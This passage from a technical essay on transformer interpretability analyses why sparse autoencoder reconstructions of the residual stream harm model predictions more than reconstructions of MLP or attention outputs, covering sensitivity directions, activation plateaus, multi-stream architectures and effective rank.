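An error $e$ in $h_n$ now changes the stream by $e/\sqrt n$, so at the 42nd sublayer the squared error shrinks by a factor of 42. If $h_n$ and $y_n$ had equal variances, the sublayer SAE would still do about 42 times less damage at equal FVU, and the whole difference would appear in $S$ instead of $V$. If we measure $h_n/\sqrt n$, the vector that the model adds, the difference appears in $V$ again.

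Post-norm transformers, which normalise the sum after each addition, also keep the stream at a fixed scale. According to *SiameseNorm* (2026), this gives each block a stronger influence than in the more common pre-norm design. The gap between the stream and the MLP output should therefore widen less with depth in a post-norm model.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half changed what later layers computed much less than skipping one in the first half did, as the late layers' smaller relative contributions would suggest. But the late layers were just as important for the model's output, so relative size alone can't account for a layer's importance.

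### The bypass around a sublayer

The size argument is easy to confuse with a separate argument about what the replacement leaves unchanged. When an SAE is spliced in at the MLP output, the old stream $r_{\text{mid}}$ still bypasses it, but an SAE on $r_{\text{out}}$ replaces the whole stream. Splicing normally happens at every token, so later attention layers can't read an intact copy from another position either.

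The bypass restricts which errors can occur, but a given error $e$ does the same damage, $D(e)$, whichever SAE made it. Suppose $r_{\text{mid}}$ and $m$ each have a variance of 4 and vary independently, so that the stream has a variance of 8. An MLP SAE that always returns the average MLP output has a squared error of 4, and so does a stream SAE with an FVU of 0.5. The MLP SAE loses everything this MLP has just computed and nothing else. The stream SAE might instead lose something an early layer wrote, such as which word the token is. If the model depends more on that older information, the stream SAE does more damage even though the errors are equally large. Later layers may also be able to compensate for a missing MLP output using what remains in the stream.

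Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that setting the residual stream to zero after layer 20 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by 17.0 nats, while zeroing the MLP output at the same layer raises it by 0.146. The ratio is almost 120, compared with fifteen for the SAEs. We would expect similar ratios if damage were proportional to squared error and only size mattered. The bypass may explain some of the difference, but zeroing also removes the average activation, which could be much larger in the stream, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bypass.

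### The first and last layers

The two arguments lead to different predictions for the last MLP in Gemma-7B, at layer 27. It has a bypass like any other MLP, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a delta loss of 1.38 nats for an SAE on it with an L0 of 20.3, nearly 80 times that of an MLP SAE at layer 20 with a similar L0. A residual-stream SAE at layer 27 with an L0 of 17.3 had a delta loss of 1.82 nats, so the gap between the MLP and the residual stream almost disappears at this layer.

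Part of the reason is poor training, which left most of the latents at this layer inactive. The results for the MLP output are also erratic. An SAE with an L0 of 59.3 raises the loss by 0.220 nats, but one with an L0 of 80.9 raises it by 0.426.

Zeroing activations doesn't involve an SAE. Setting the residual stream to zero after the last layer gives a loss of 12.45 nats. Only a normalisation and the output matrix remain after that point, so a zero vector gives every token the same probability, and the loss is the natural logarithm of Gemma's vocabulary size, about 256,000. Setting only the last MLP's output to zero gives a higher loss, 26.11 nats. The model then gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about five in a trillion, compared with four in a million for a uniform guess.

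So if the model turns the stream that bypasses the last MLP directly into a prediction, the result is worse than a prediction made with no information at all. The last MLP must change the stream drastically, which is unlikely if its output is a small fraction of the whole. The rise in relative contributions over the last few layers of Llama fits this. The additive derivation still holds, since it implies that the gap should close where the MLP output is about as large as the stream. The assumption that one sublayer's output is small fails at this layer. The bypass argument is weaker than the additive one here, because the bypass is intact and offers no protection.

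We might also expect a small gap at the first layer, because the stream there contains only the embedding and two sublayer outputs. If all three were equally long and at right angles, the stream's squared length would be only three times that of the MLP output. There is little direct evidence. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first MLP changes the stream only slightly, but this was in a transformer trained on a synthetic task with variables and operations, which may have little in common with a language model. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work by Lad and colleagues in which removing a layer did little harm to language models unless it was the first or last. This suggests that the first layer's output is unusually important, but doesn't show whether its MLP or its attention is responsible.

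### Models with several residual streams

Several models released in 2026 no longer have a single stream. DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek (2026) released in April, uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), a design with parallel streams. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the four streams of the V4-Flash version and name two other models with four, Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $X$, a sublayer $F$ in V4-Flash updates them as follows:

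$$X_{\text{new}} = H^{\text{res}} X + (H^{\text{post}})^{\top} F(H^{\text{pre}} X).$$

The read weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input for the sublayer. The write weights $H^{\text{post}}$ set how much of the output goes to each stream, and the matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the old streams with one another.

An error $e$ in the sublayer's output changes stream $i$ by $w_i e$, where $w_i$ is its write weight. An SAE covering all four streams could make the same error, so the additive derivation still holds for the full set, which also has no bypass. An SAE on just one stream has a bypass through the other three. How much this helps depends on the next sublayer's read weights. If they are 0.7 for one stream and 0.3 for another, an error of length 1 enters the sublayer's input with length 0.7 if it is in the first stream and 0.3 if it is in the second.

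Zhao and colleagues found that a typical sublayer in V4-Flash reads from and writes to about two of the four streams. The dominant streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 have the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second half. An error in stream 0 should therefore affect many early sublayers strongly but few late ones. The streams also barely mix in the second half, so a late error mostly stays in its stream, while an early one spreads. Turning off mixing in the second half raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only 1.9 percent, compared with 41 percent in the first half.

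The less-used streams still matter. Keeping only the two largest read weights for each token raised perplexity by 12 percent, and doing the same for write weights raised it by 14 percent. The streams have an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer, so they aren't copies of one another.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested the bypass more directly. They trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams, set two streams to zero at one layer, and then restored one of the two. Averaged over layers, restoring one stream undid 58 to 84 percent of the KL divergence, depending on the pair and on which stream they restored.

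If the damage from losing two streams were the sum of the damage from losing each, the percentages recovered by restoring one and by restoring the other would add up to 100. In the results of Peng and colleagues, they add up to between 138 and 155 for every pair. Losing one stream therefore does, on average, much less than half the damage of losing both, which means the remaining streams partly compensate for the loss. The experiment removed streams completely in a small model, so the benefit could be different for ordinary SAE errors in a model like V4-Flash.

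Attention residuals depart further from the standard design. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, object that adding every output with the same weight makes the stream grow without control. In their design, layers choose among earlier outputs instead. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and sum to one. An error $e$ in $v_i$ changes this input by $\alpha_{l,i}\,e$, and also shifts the weights, because the model computes them from the outputs.

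This design has no single vector on which all later layers depend. Replacing $a_l$ directly affects only layer $l$, and later layers can still use the intact earlier outputs. Replacing an output $v_i$, however, can affect every later layer. Errors in a layer's input could therefore do less damage than errors in an output that many layers use, which would reverse the order found in Gemma.

A version that uses fewer computing resources restores part of the old structure by adding up the outputs within each block of layers and having later layers select among the block sums. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight sublayers. Each block sum acts as a short residual stream. If the outputs have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the squared length of the sum is at most eight times that of one output, regardless of the model's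 depth.

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are easy to inspect but don't reliably predict the damage. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports an experiment that masked groups of sources in a 0.6-billion-parameter model of this block type and rescaled the remaining weights. Removing one group had no detectable effect, even though its average weight was substantial.

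## Direction of the error and sensitivity of later layers

Two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. The factor $S$, the damage per unit of squared error, reflects this difference. For small errors, we can work out what $S$ consists of.

### Damage as a weighted squared error

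A language model's last step gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose a reconstruction error changes the logit of token $v$ by $\delta_v$. The spliced model's probability $q(v)$ is then proportional to $p(v)\,e^{\delta_v}$, and the KL divergence becomes

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \ln \sum_v p(v)\,e^{\delta_v} - \sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v.$$

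For small changes, the first term is approximately $\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v + \tfrac12 \text{Var}_p(\delta)$, where $\text{Var}_p$ is the variance of the logit change when tokens have the original model's probabilities. The first-order parts cancel, which leaves

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac12\,\text{Var}_p(\delta).$$

They have to cancel because the KL divergence is never negative and is zero when there is no error, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero.

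In an earlier example with a vocabulary of two tokens, splicing lowered a probability from 0.5 to 0.4. That corresponds to logit changes of −0.203 and +0.203, which have a variance of 0.0411. The approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.0206, and the exact value is 0.0204.

A small error $e$ changes the logits roughly in proportion, so $\delta \approx -Je$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Substituting this gives

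$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \tfrac12\,e^{\top} H e, \qquad H = J^{\top}\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J.$$

The sensitivity matrix $H$ has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own sensitivity. The damage is half the sum, over these directions, of the squared error along each direction times its sensitivity. $H$ depends on the text because both $J$ and $p$ do. When splicing happens at every token, $e$ has to include the errors at all positions, because attention carries an error at one token into predictions at later ones.

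If we measure damage by KL divergence, $S$ is therefore half the average sensitivity, with each direction weighted by its share of the squared error. The MLP output and the outgoing residual stream have the same damage function, so they have the same $H$.

Delta loss, by contrast, has the first-order term $\sum_v p(v)\,\delta_v - \delta_t$, where $t$ is the actual next token. This term averages to zero if the next tokens are distributed according to the model's predictions, but it may not on real text. When it doesn't, a small error can lower the loss, which is how the negative delta losses in Gemma arise.

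### A worse reconstruction that does less harm

Suppose an activation has two entries, both with mean zero. The first has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.001, and the second has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2.

SAE A reproduces the first entry exactly and always returns zero for the second. Its mean squared error is 1, so its FVU is 1/101, or about 0.01. The damage is $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.1$ nats.

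SAE B reproduces the second entry exactly but has a mean squared error of 20 on the first. Its FVU is 20/101, or about 0.2, and the damage is $\tfrac12 \times 0.001 \times 20 = 0.01$ nats.

SAE B has 20 times the FVU of SAE A but does a tenth of the damage, so $S$ is 200 times as large for A as for B. Training on squared error still favours A. Whether real SAEs have this problem depends on how well the directions in which activations vary match those to which later layers are sensitive.

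### SAE errors compared with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors point in unusually harmful directions, using about two million tokens of text and GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. He replaced each residual-stream activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. The random error is equally likely to point in any direction in the 768-dimensional stream, so in the quadratic approximation its expected damage is half its squared length times the average sensitivity across directions. Dividing the KL divergence caused by the SAE reconstruction by that caused by the random point shows how much more sensitive the model is to the SAE's errors than to an average error of the same size.

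The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the SAE reconstructions as for the random points, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was two to four times as large. The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so the difference didn't come from a few extreme tokens.

Gurnee tested two possible explanations for the gap. The first was that SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations. But shortening the original to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, produced almost no KL divergence. We would expect this if later sublayers normalise their inputs, because sensitivity along the activation's own direction is then very low. The second was that SAE errors at different tokens might reinforce one another, while independent random errors wouldn't. To test this, Gurnee replaced a single token's activation and followed the predictions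 at the next 16 tokens. The gap remained, and at the replaced token the ratio was still above two at every layer.

The ratio varied a lot between tokens. Gurnee compared individual reconstructions, each against 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more.

A replication on attention SAEs, which read the concatenated head results $z$, gave ratios of only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one layer's output is a much smaller change than replacing the whole stream. That isn't a sufficient explanation. A smaller change reduces the damage from both kinds of error, and in the quadratic approximation it leaves their ratio the same. The lower ratio suggests instead that attention SAEs' errors are closer to random in their effect. Even if we take the most extreme values, the ratios for the stream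 and for attention differ only by a factor of five, while the gap in damage at layer 20 of Gemma-7B is almost ninetyfold. Direction could contribute to such a gap but probably doesn't explain most of it. (The ratios don't include any difference in average sensitivity between the two locations, because each has its own random baseline.)

Comparing an SAE's error with an error in a random direction may make the SAE look worse than it is. Suppose activations vary in only half of the stream's directions, and the other half have no effect on later layers. Half of the random error's squared length then lies in directions that have no effect, while all of the SAE's error lies in directions that do. The ratio would be two even if nothing were wrong with the SAE.

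Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested a fairer baseline. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference between the two as the direction of the error. Such an error is larger in directions where real activations vary more. The KL divergence it caused was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same. Using the difference between two real activations gave similar results.

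An earlier version of this baseline pointed from the activation under test towards an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim found that this direction made the error more harmful, because part of the error subtracted the original activation. Their baseline avoids this by taking its direction from two unrelated activations.

Most of the apparent pathology seems to come from the baseline. GPT-2 is more sensitive in the directions in which its activations vary, so any approximation whose errors lie in those directions will do more damage than random noise of the same size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the replies as showing that the effect disappears, but that is too strong, since Lee and Heimersheim found that the match varied considerably between layers.

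### Where the quadratic approximation fails

According to the quadratic approximation, doubling an error quadruples the damage. In real models, small errors often do less damage than this predicts, and then the damage rises abruptly as the error grows. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel rotated activations of GPT-2 small away from their original direction while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from artificial activations with realistic statistics, the KL divergence rose immediately.

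We can compare this angle with an SAE's error. If activations average zero and the error is at right angles to the reconstruction, the FVU is the squared sine of the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. An FVU of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 27 degrees, and an FVU of 0.41 to 40 degrees. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 could therefore stay on the plateau in principle. In practice, SAEs with similar FVUs do harm the model, partly because splicing in an SAE changes the activations at every token, while Heimersheim and Mendel changed only those at the last token, near the start of the model.

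Plateaus can widen the gap in damage between locations. If the stream has 15 times the variance of an MLP output, an MLP SAE with an FVU of 0.2 turns the stream by about 7 degrees, while a stream SAE with the same FVU turns it by about 27. The smaller error could lie well inside the plateau while the larger one is near its edge. The stream SAE would then do more than 15 times as much damage, even if both errors pointed in equally sensitive directions.

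Plateaus also make $S$ at a given location depend on the length of the error. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened SAE errors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and typically saw a plateau followed by a roughly linear rise. If the damage is zero up to a length of 20 and then rises by 0.01 nats per unit of length, $S$ is zero at length 20, 0.000125 at length 40 and 0.000094 at length 80. A sensitivity calculated from derivatives would be zero and would predict none of the damage from the longer errors.

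In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word and moved gradually from one activation to the other. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output (the plateau) and then switched quickly to the second's. Each later layer made the switch sharper. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without normalisation layers behaved almost identically.

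An error early in the model therefore passes through more MLPs that can suppress it. This fits the results for Gemma-7B's residual stream, where damage rises from 0.031 nats at layer 6 to 0.235 nats at layer 20. The comparison is only suggestive, because the SAEs at those layers may also differ in accuracy.

There is a separate question of whether a sensitivity matrix describes the effect of direction correctly, even if we allow for plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, modelled the response to a perturbation $v$ as

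$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\lvert f_i^{\top} v\rvert^{\,p}\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate feature directions (directions that may stand for concepts), the $w_i$ are their sensitivities, and $F$ can be any function of one number. With $p = 2$, the sum is a quadratic form like $e^{\top}He$. With a higher $p$, an error concentrated on one feature has more effect than an equally long error spread over several.

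Researchers measured how far they had to rotate an activation towards each of two directions, and towards mixtures of the two, before the later layers responded strongly. For directions that separate concepts such as gender or wealth, the median $p$ was 2.3 in Gemma 2 9B. Directions from SAEs gave a median of 2.19, and random directions gave about 2. The result for concept directions held in five other models.

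The exponent's departure from 2 matters in theory because a quadratic form on a stream with $d$ entries has at most $d$ independent sensitivities, so it can't single out many more than $d$ features. In practice, the departure may have only a modest effect on the damage an SAE does. If two features are equally sensitive and $p = 2.3$, an error split evenly between them must be only about 5 percent longer than an error on one of them to produce the same response. For an even split among 100 equally sensitive features, it must be 35 percent longer. A sensitivity matrix is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of direction among errors of similar length, but a poor guide to how damage grows with size.

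Plateaus might exist because later layers correct errors. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another, and a model must suppress this interference to compute with them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence of error correction in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Real activations usually grow longer through a layer, but artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at the normal rate, as if the model had moved them towards the region where real ones lie. Pairs of real activations were also separated by a barrier, a zone where small differences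 expand, while pairs of artificial activations usually shared one region.

SAE reconstructions may not fully benefit from this. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by combining SAE latents with realistic statistics. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler combinations did, but still had no plateaus around them. An SAE's reconstruction of a real activation might do better, since it stays close to that activation.

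### What SAEs leave out

Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". To measure how much of it is predictable, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation $x$ to the error $x - \hat x$ for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, then tested the map on new tokens. It explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that these percentages are averages over the vector's entries, which needn't equal the share of the total squared error. The squared length of the error was more predictable, at 70 to 95 percent.

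This splits the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. If the linear part is large, the SAE consistently misses the same directions. Shrinkage is a linear error, because the SAE returns a shorter copy of the activation. The reconstructions from Gemma Scope were about 10 percent too short, but the predicted error pointed only partly along the activation, so shrinkage explains only part of the linear error.

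Wider dictionaries mainly reduce the linear part. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the FVU as

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317},$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. The nonlinear part stayed at roughly 0.12 throughout, so its share of the error rises from about 39 to 56 percent. If the fit holds beyond the widths they tested, no dictionary at this L0 would get below an FVU of 0.186.

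Engels and colleagues measured how much each part of the error raises the loss by adding one part at a time back to the reconstruction. Each part reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part. In the SAE with 16,384 latents, the two parts were about equally large, so each accounts for roughly half of the increase in loss.

The nonlinear part is therefore harder to remove but no more harmful per unit of error. When new SAEs were trained on each part, they also reconstructed the nonlinear part less well (FVU 0.59) than the linear part (FVU 0.54). Linear maps from the outputs of SAEs on the earlier stream, the preceding layer's attention output and its MLP output each explained at most 10 percent of the total error in the stream.

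### Massive activations and misleading variance

Massive activations can give a poor reconstruction a good FVU, and they can also make a good reconstruction look bad. They reach thousands of times the typical size, mostly on the first token of a text. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, explains that they form early in the model, change little in later layers and hardly depend on the text. Setting the largest few to zero makes the model collapse.

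Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. The activations of the last 999 have a mean close to zero and an average squared distance of 100 from that mean, and the first token's activation is 1,000 units away from it. The total variance is then about 1,099, and the first token contributes 91 percent of it.

An SAE that reproduces the first token's activation exactly but misses 30 percent of the variance on the other tokens has an FVU of 0.03. A second SAE that misses only 10 percent on the other tokens but halves the first token's activation has an FVU of 0.24. The second SAE looks far worse by FVU, although it is better on 999 of the 1,000 tokens. Its error on the first token probably does little harm, because the next sublayer normalises its input, and halving an activation dominated by a few huge entries barely changes its direction.

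This problem mainly affects the residual stream. An entry that stays constant across layers is in the stream at every layer, but it appears only in the outputs of the sublayers that wrote it. Including the first token in the FVU can therefore make SAEs on the stream look better or worse than SAEs on MLP outputs for a reason that has little to do with the model's behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of this problem in Gemma Scope by excluding start-of-text tokens.

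The size of massive activations isn't closely tied to a model's quality either. Vemula trained several models with 290 million parameters and measured the ratio of the largest entry's size to the median entry's. It was 28.3 in a standard transformer and 6.8 in one that normalises the vectors attention compares, though the two predicted text about equally well. Vemula also built a model with a second, protected stream that it uses to make predictions. Massive activations reappeared in that stream, with a ratio of 7.0, and were even more concentrated on the first token. Vemula concludes that they probably serve a function.

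An SAE can also use many latents for a direction because it has high variance, even when it has almost no effect on the output. Shi and colleagues recount an example in GPT-2 small from *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). At one location, replacing the value along the highest-variance direction with the value from another input had essentially no effect on the output, except at the first position. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions used two.

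High variance is no evidence that a direction is unimportant. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a small linear component next to an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to absorb whatever the SAE represents inefficiently. The component learned 24 directions, which largely coincided with those of highest variance and with the outlier entries. Removing them multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions of highest variance multiplied it by only 2.8, even though the two sets were almost identical geometrically. A slight change in which directions an approximation loses can therefore greatly change the damage.

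Parts of an activation with little variance can also have a large effect on the output. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found directions that strongly affect the probability of particular words. Combinations of 16 such directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in vectors representing concepts. Swapping this part between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the remainder was swapped. The difference is partly due to the method, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the output. Even so, an SAE that missed only this 6 to 7 percent of the variance would lose most of the effect in this task.

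### Training SAEs on the model's output

If the direction of the error matters, it should be possible to reduce the damage without reducing the error. Braun and colleagues did this by training SAEs end to end. They spliced each SAE into GPT-2 small during training and minimised the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions, plus a penalty on active latents. The objective did not include the squared reconstruction error. The table shows delta losses for SAEs on the residual stream.

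| Layer | Ordinary SAE: delta loss (L0) | End-to-end SAE: delta loss (L0) | End-to-end SAE that also matches later layers: delta loss (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layers 2 and 6, end-to-end training cut the damage by more than half. At layer 10 the improvement was smaller, although the end-to-end SAEs there also used fewer latents. Making the ordinary SAEs wider or training them on twice as much text didn't noticeably narrow the gap at layer 6.

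The purely end-to-end SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, as SAE B did in the two-entry example. Unlike in that example, though, a spliced model could reach similar predictions through a different computation, in which case the SAE wouldn't describe what the original model does. Two findings suggest that this happens. Activations in later layers differed much more from the originals than they did with ordinary SAEs, and SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also minimises the squared error at all later layers. It kept most of the improvement, and its latents were similar across runs.

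The damage also stays low only for errors of about the size seen in training. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of end-to-end SAEs at layer 6, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The errors of ordinary SAEs behaved much more like the baseline with realistic covariance.

The fine-tuning in Gemma Scope 2 combines the KL divergence with the squared error. This rewards an SAE for moving its errors into directions to which later layers are less sensitive, but still penalises it when its output is far from the original activation.

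Braun and colleagues trained SAEs only on the residual stream, so their results don't show whether other locations would benefit equally. If end-to-end training reduced the damage at Gemma-7B's residual stream to 45 percent of its current value and left the damage at the MLP output unchanged, the fifteenfold gap at layer 20 would still be almost sevenfold.

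## Dimensions, redundancy and where information is concentrated

At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, approximating the residual stream does about 15 times as much damage as approximating the MLP output. Whether this means the stream holds more of the model's information depends on what "information is concentrated somewhere" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

Saying that information is concentrated at a location can mean that the location is a bottleneck, which everything that later layers receive must pass through. The architecture determines whether this is true, so no experiment is needed. In a standard transformer, the residual stream between two layers is a bottleneck, but a single sublayer's output is not.

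It can also mean that the location is important, in the sense that removing the activation does a lot of harm. Ablation experiments test this by replacing the activation with something uninformative.

It can instead mean that a few directions carry all the information the model needs. Researchers test this by keeping only some of the directions and measuring how well the model still predicts text.

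Lastly, it can mean that the information is readable. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activation. A probe can partly learn the task by itself, so researchers compare its accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes this check.

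A location can be important and a bottleneck without being more compact or readable than other locations. Suppose two sublayers each write the same yes-or-no fact into the stream, and a later layer needs only one copy. Removing either sublayer alone does no damage, but removing the stream, which carries both copies, raises the loss by 2 nats. Yet the fact takes up one dimension in the stream and in each sublayer's output, and a probe could read it equally well at all three places.

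In real models too, activations can be most compact before the answer is readable. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) tested 14 language models on multiple-choice prompts from 12 benchmarks. Within a prompt, the activations at different tokens spanned the fewest independent directions in the middle layers, but the right answer became readable only well after that.

### Effective rank at the three locations

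The most detailed comparison of compactness comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They collected 10 million activation vectors at each location, with attention read after the output matrix $W_O$. They subtracted the mean and discarded the rare vectors of extreme length. A singular value decomposition then gave them a set of perpendicular directions and, for each direction, a singular value $\sigma_k$ proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. The effective rank is

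$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If activations vary equally along $d$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $d$. With two directions whose singular values are 3 and 1, it is 1.75.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the attention outputs at layers 7, 15 and 23 had effective ranks of 2,351, 2,506 and 2,654. The residual stream's were 3,664, 3,611 and 3,634.

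The attention output ranks below the MLP output in every model that Wang and colleagues tested, but it does not always rank below the residual stream. The table shows some of their results for middle layers.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
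| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

A single dominant direction in the stream could explain the low values for Qwen3. Suppose 4,095 directions vary equally and one more direction has 99 percent of the total variance. The effective rank is then about 1,985, even though the other directions are unchanged. Delisle and Tan found directions almost this dominant in several models, including an earlier Qwen.

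Effective rank can be high even when one direction has most of the variance. In the same calculation, if the extra direction has 90 percent of the variance, the effective rank is still about 3,390, or 83 percent of the dimensions, because the formula uses standard deviations instead of variances, which gives the many weak directions more weight. An effective rank near 90 percent therefore means that activations vary noticeably in most directions, though the variance may be spread unevenly.

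Effective rank also doesn't reflect how the model uses the activations, so Wang and colleagues ran a second test on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They kept only the directions with the largest singular values and added more until the model recovered more than 99 percent of the loss. The attention output needed 39.1 percent of its dimensions (about 1,600), the MLP output 95.3 percent (about 3,900) and the residual stream 96.9 percent (about 3,970).

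The 99 percent mark allows a different loss increase at each location, equal to 1 percent of the increase that zeroing causes there. In Gemma-7B at layer 20, zeroing raises the loss by 17.0 nats at the stream, 0.146 at the MLP output and roughly 0.03 at the attention output, so the mark would allow increases of about 0.17, 0.0015 and 0.0003 nats. If Llama is similar, the stream needs the most dimensions even though its standard is by far the loosest. Allowing the same loss increase everywhere would then widen the differences between the locations, so their order is probably real.

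The percentages are upper limits on how many dimensions the model needs, because the directions with the most variance aren't always the ones that later layers use. In the earlier two-entry example, keeping only the high-variance entry raises the loss by 0.1 nats, compared with 0.05 for keeping only the low-variance one. A method that chose directions by their effect on the output might need far fewer than 3,970 dimensions in the stream.

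A single task can depend on very few directions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether short factual statements were true. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons with an outsized influence on the judgment. Setting these neurons to their values on a statement with the opposite truth value reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57 percent. Each neuron writes along one direction of the residual stream, so about half of this preference depends on one or two directions, even though general text appears to use almost all of the stream's dimensions.

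### Why attention outputs have fewer dimensions

The attention output is $a = W_O z$, where $z$ is the concatenated result of the heads. Its variance along a direction $u$ of length one is

$$\text{Var}(u^{\top}a) = \lVert v\rVert^2\;\text{Var}(\hat v^{\top} z), \qquad v = W_O^{\top}u, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The variance can therefore be small either because $z$ varies little along the corresponding direction $\hat v$ or because $W_O$ shrinks that direction. Wang and colleagues computed both factors for each singular direction. The singular values of $a$ closely followed the contribution of $z$ for the strongest directions, while their drop for the weakest ones came mainly from $W_O$.

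In an earlier example, $z$ had two equally variable entries, which $W_O$ multiplied by 10 and 0.1. The effective rank of $z$ is 2, but that of $W_O z$ is only 1.06.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write to some of the same dimensions. Each head can write to only as many dimensions as it has entries. In a standard transformer, these numbers add up to exactly the width of the stream, so the heads cover all of its dimensions only if no two of them write to the same one. In some models, the heads can't cover every dimension even without overlap. For example, $z$ in Gemma 2 2B has fewer entries than the stream, so the attention output can span at most 89 percent of the stream's dimensions.

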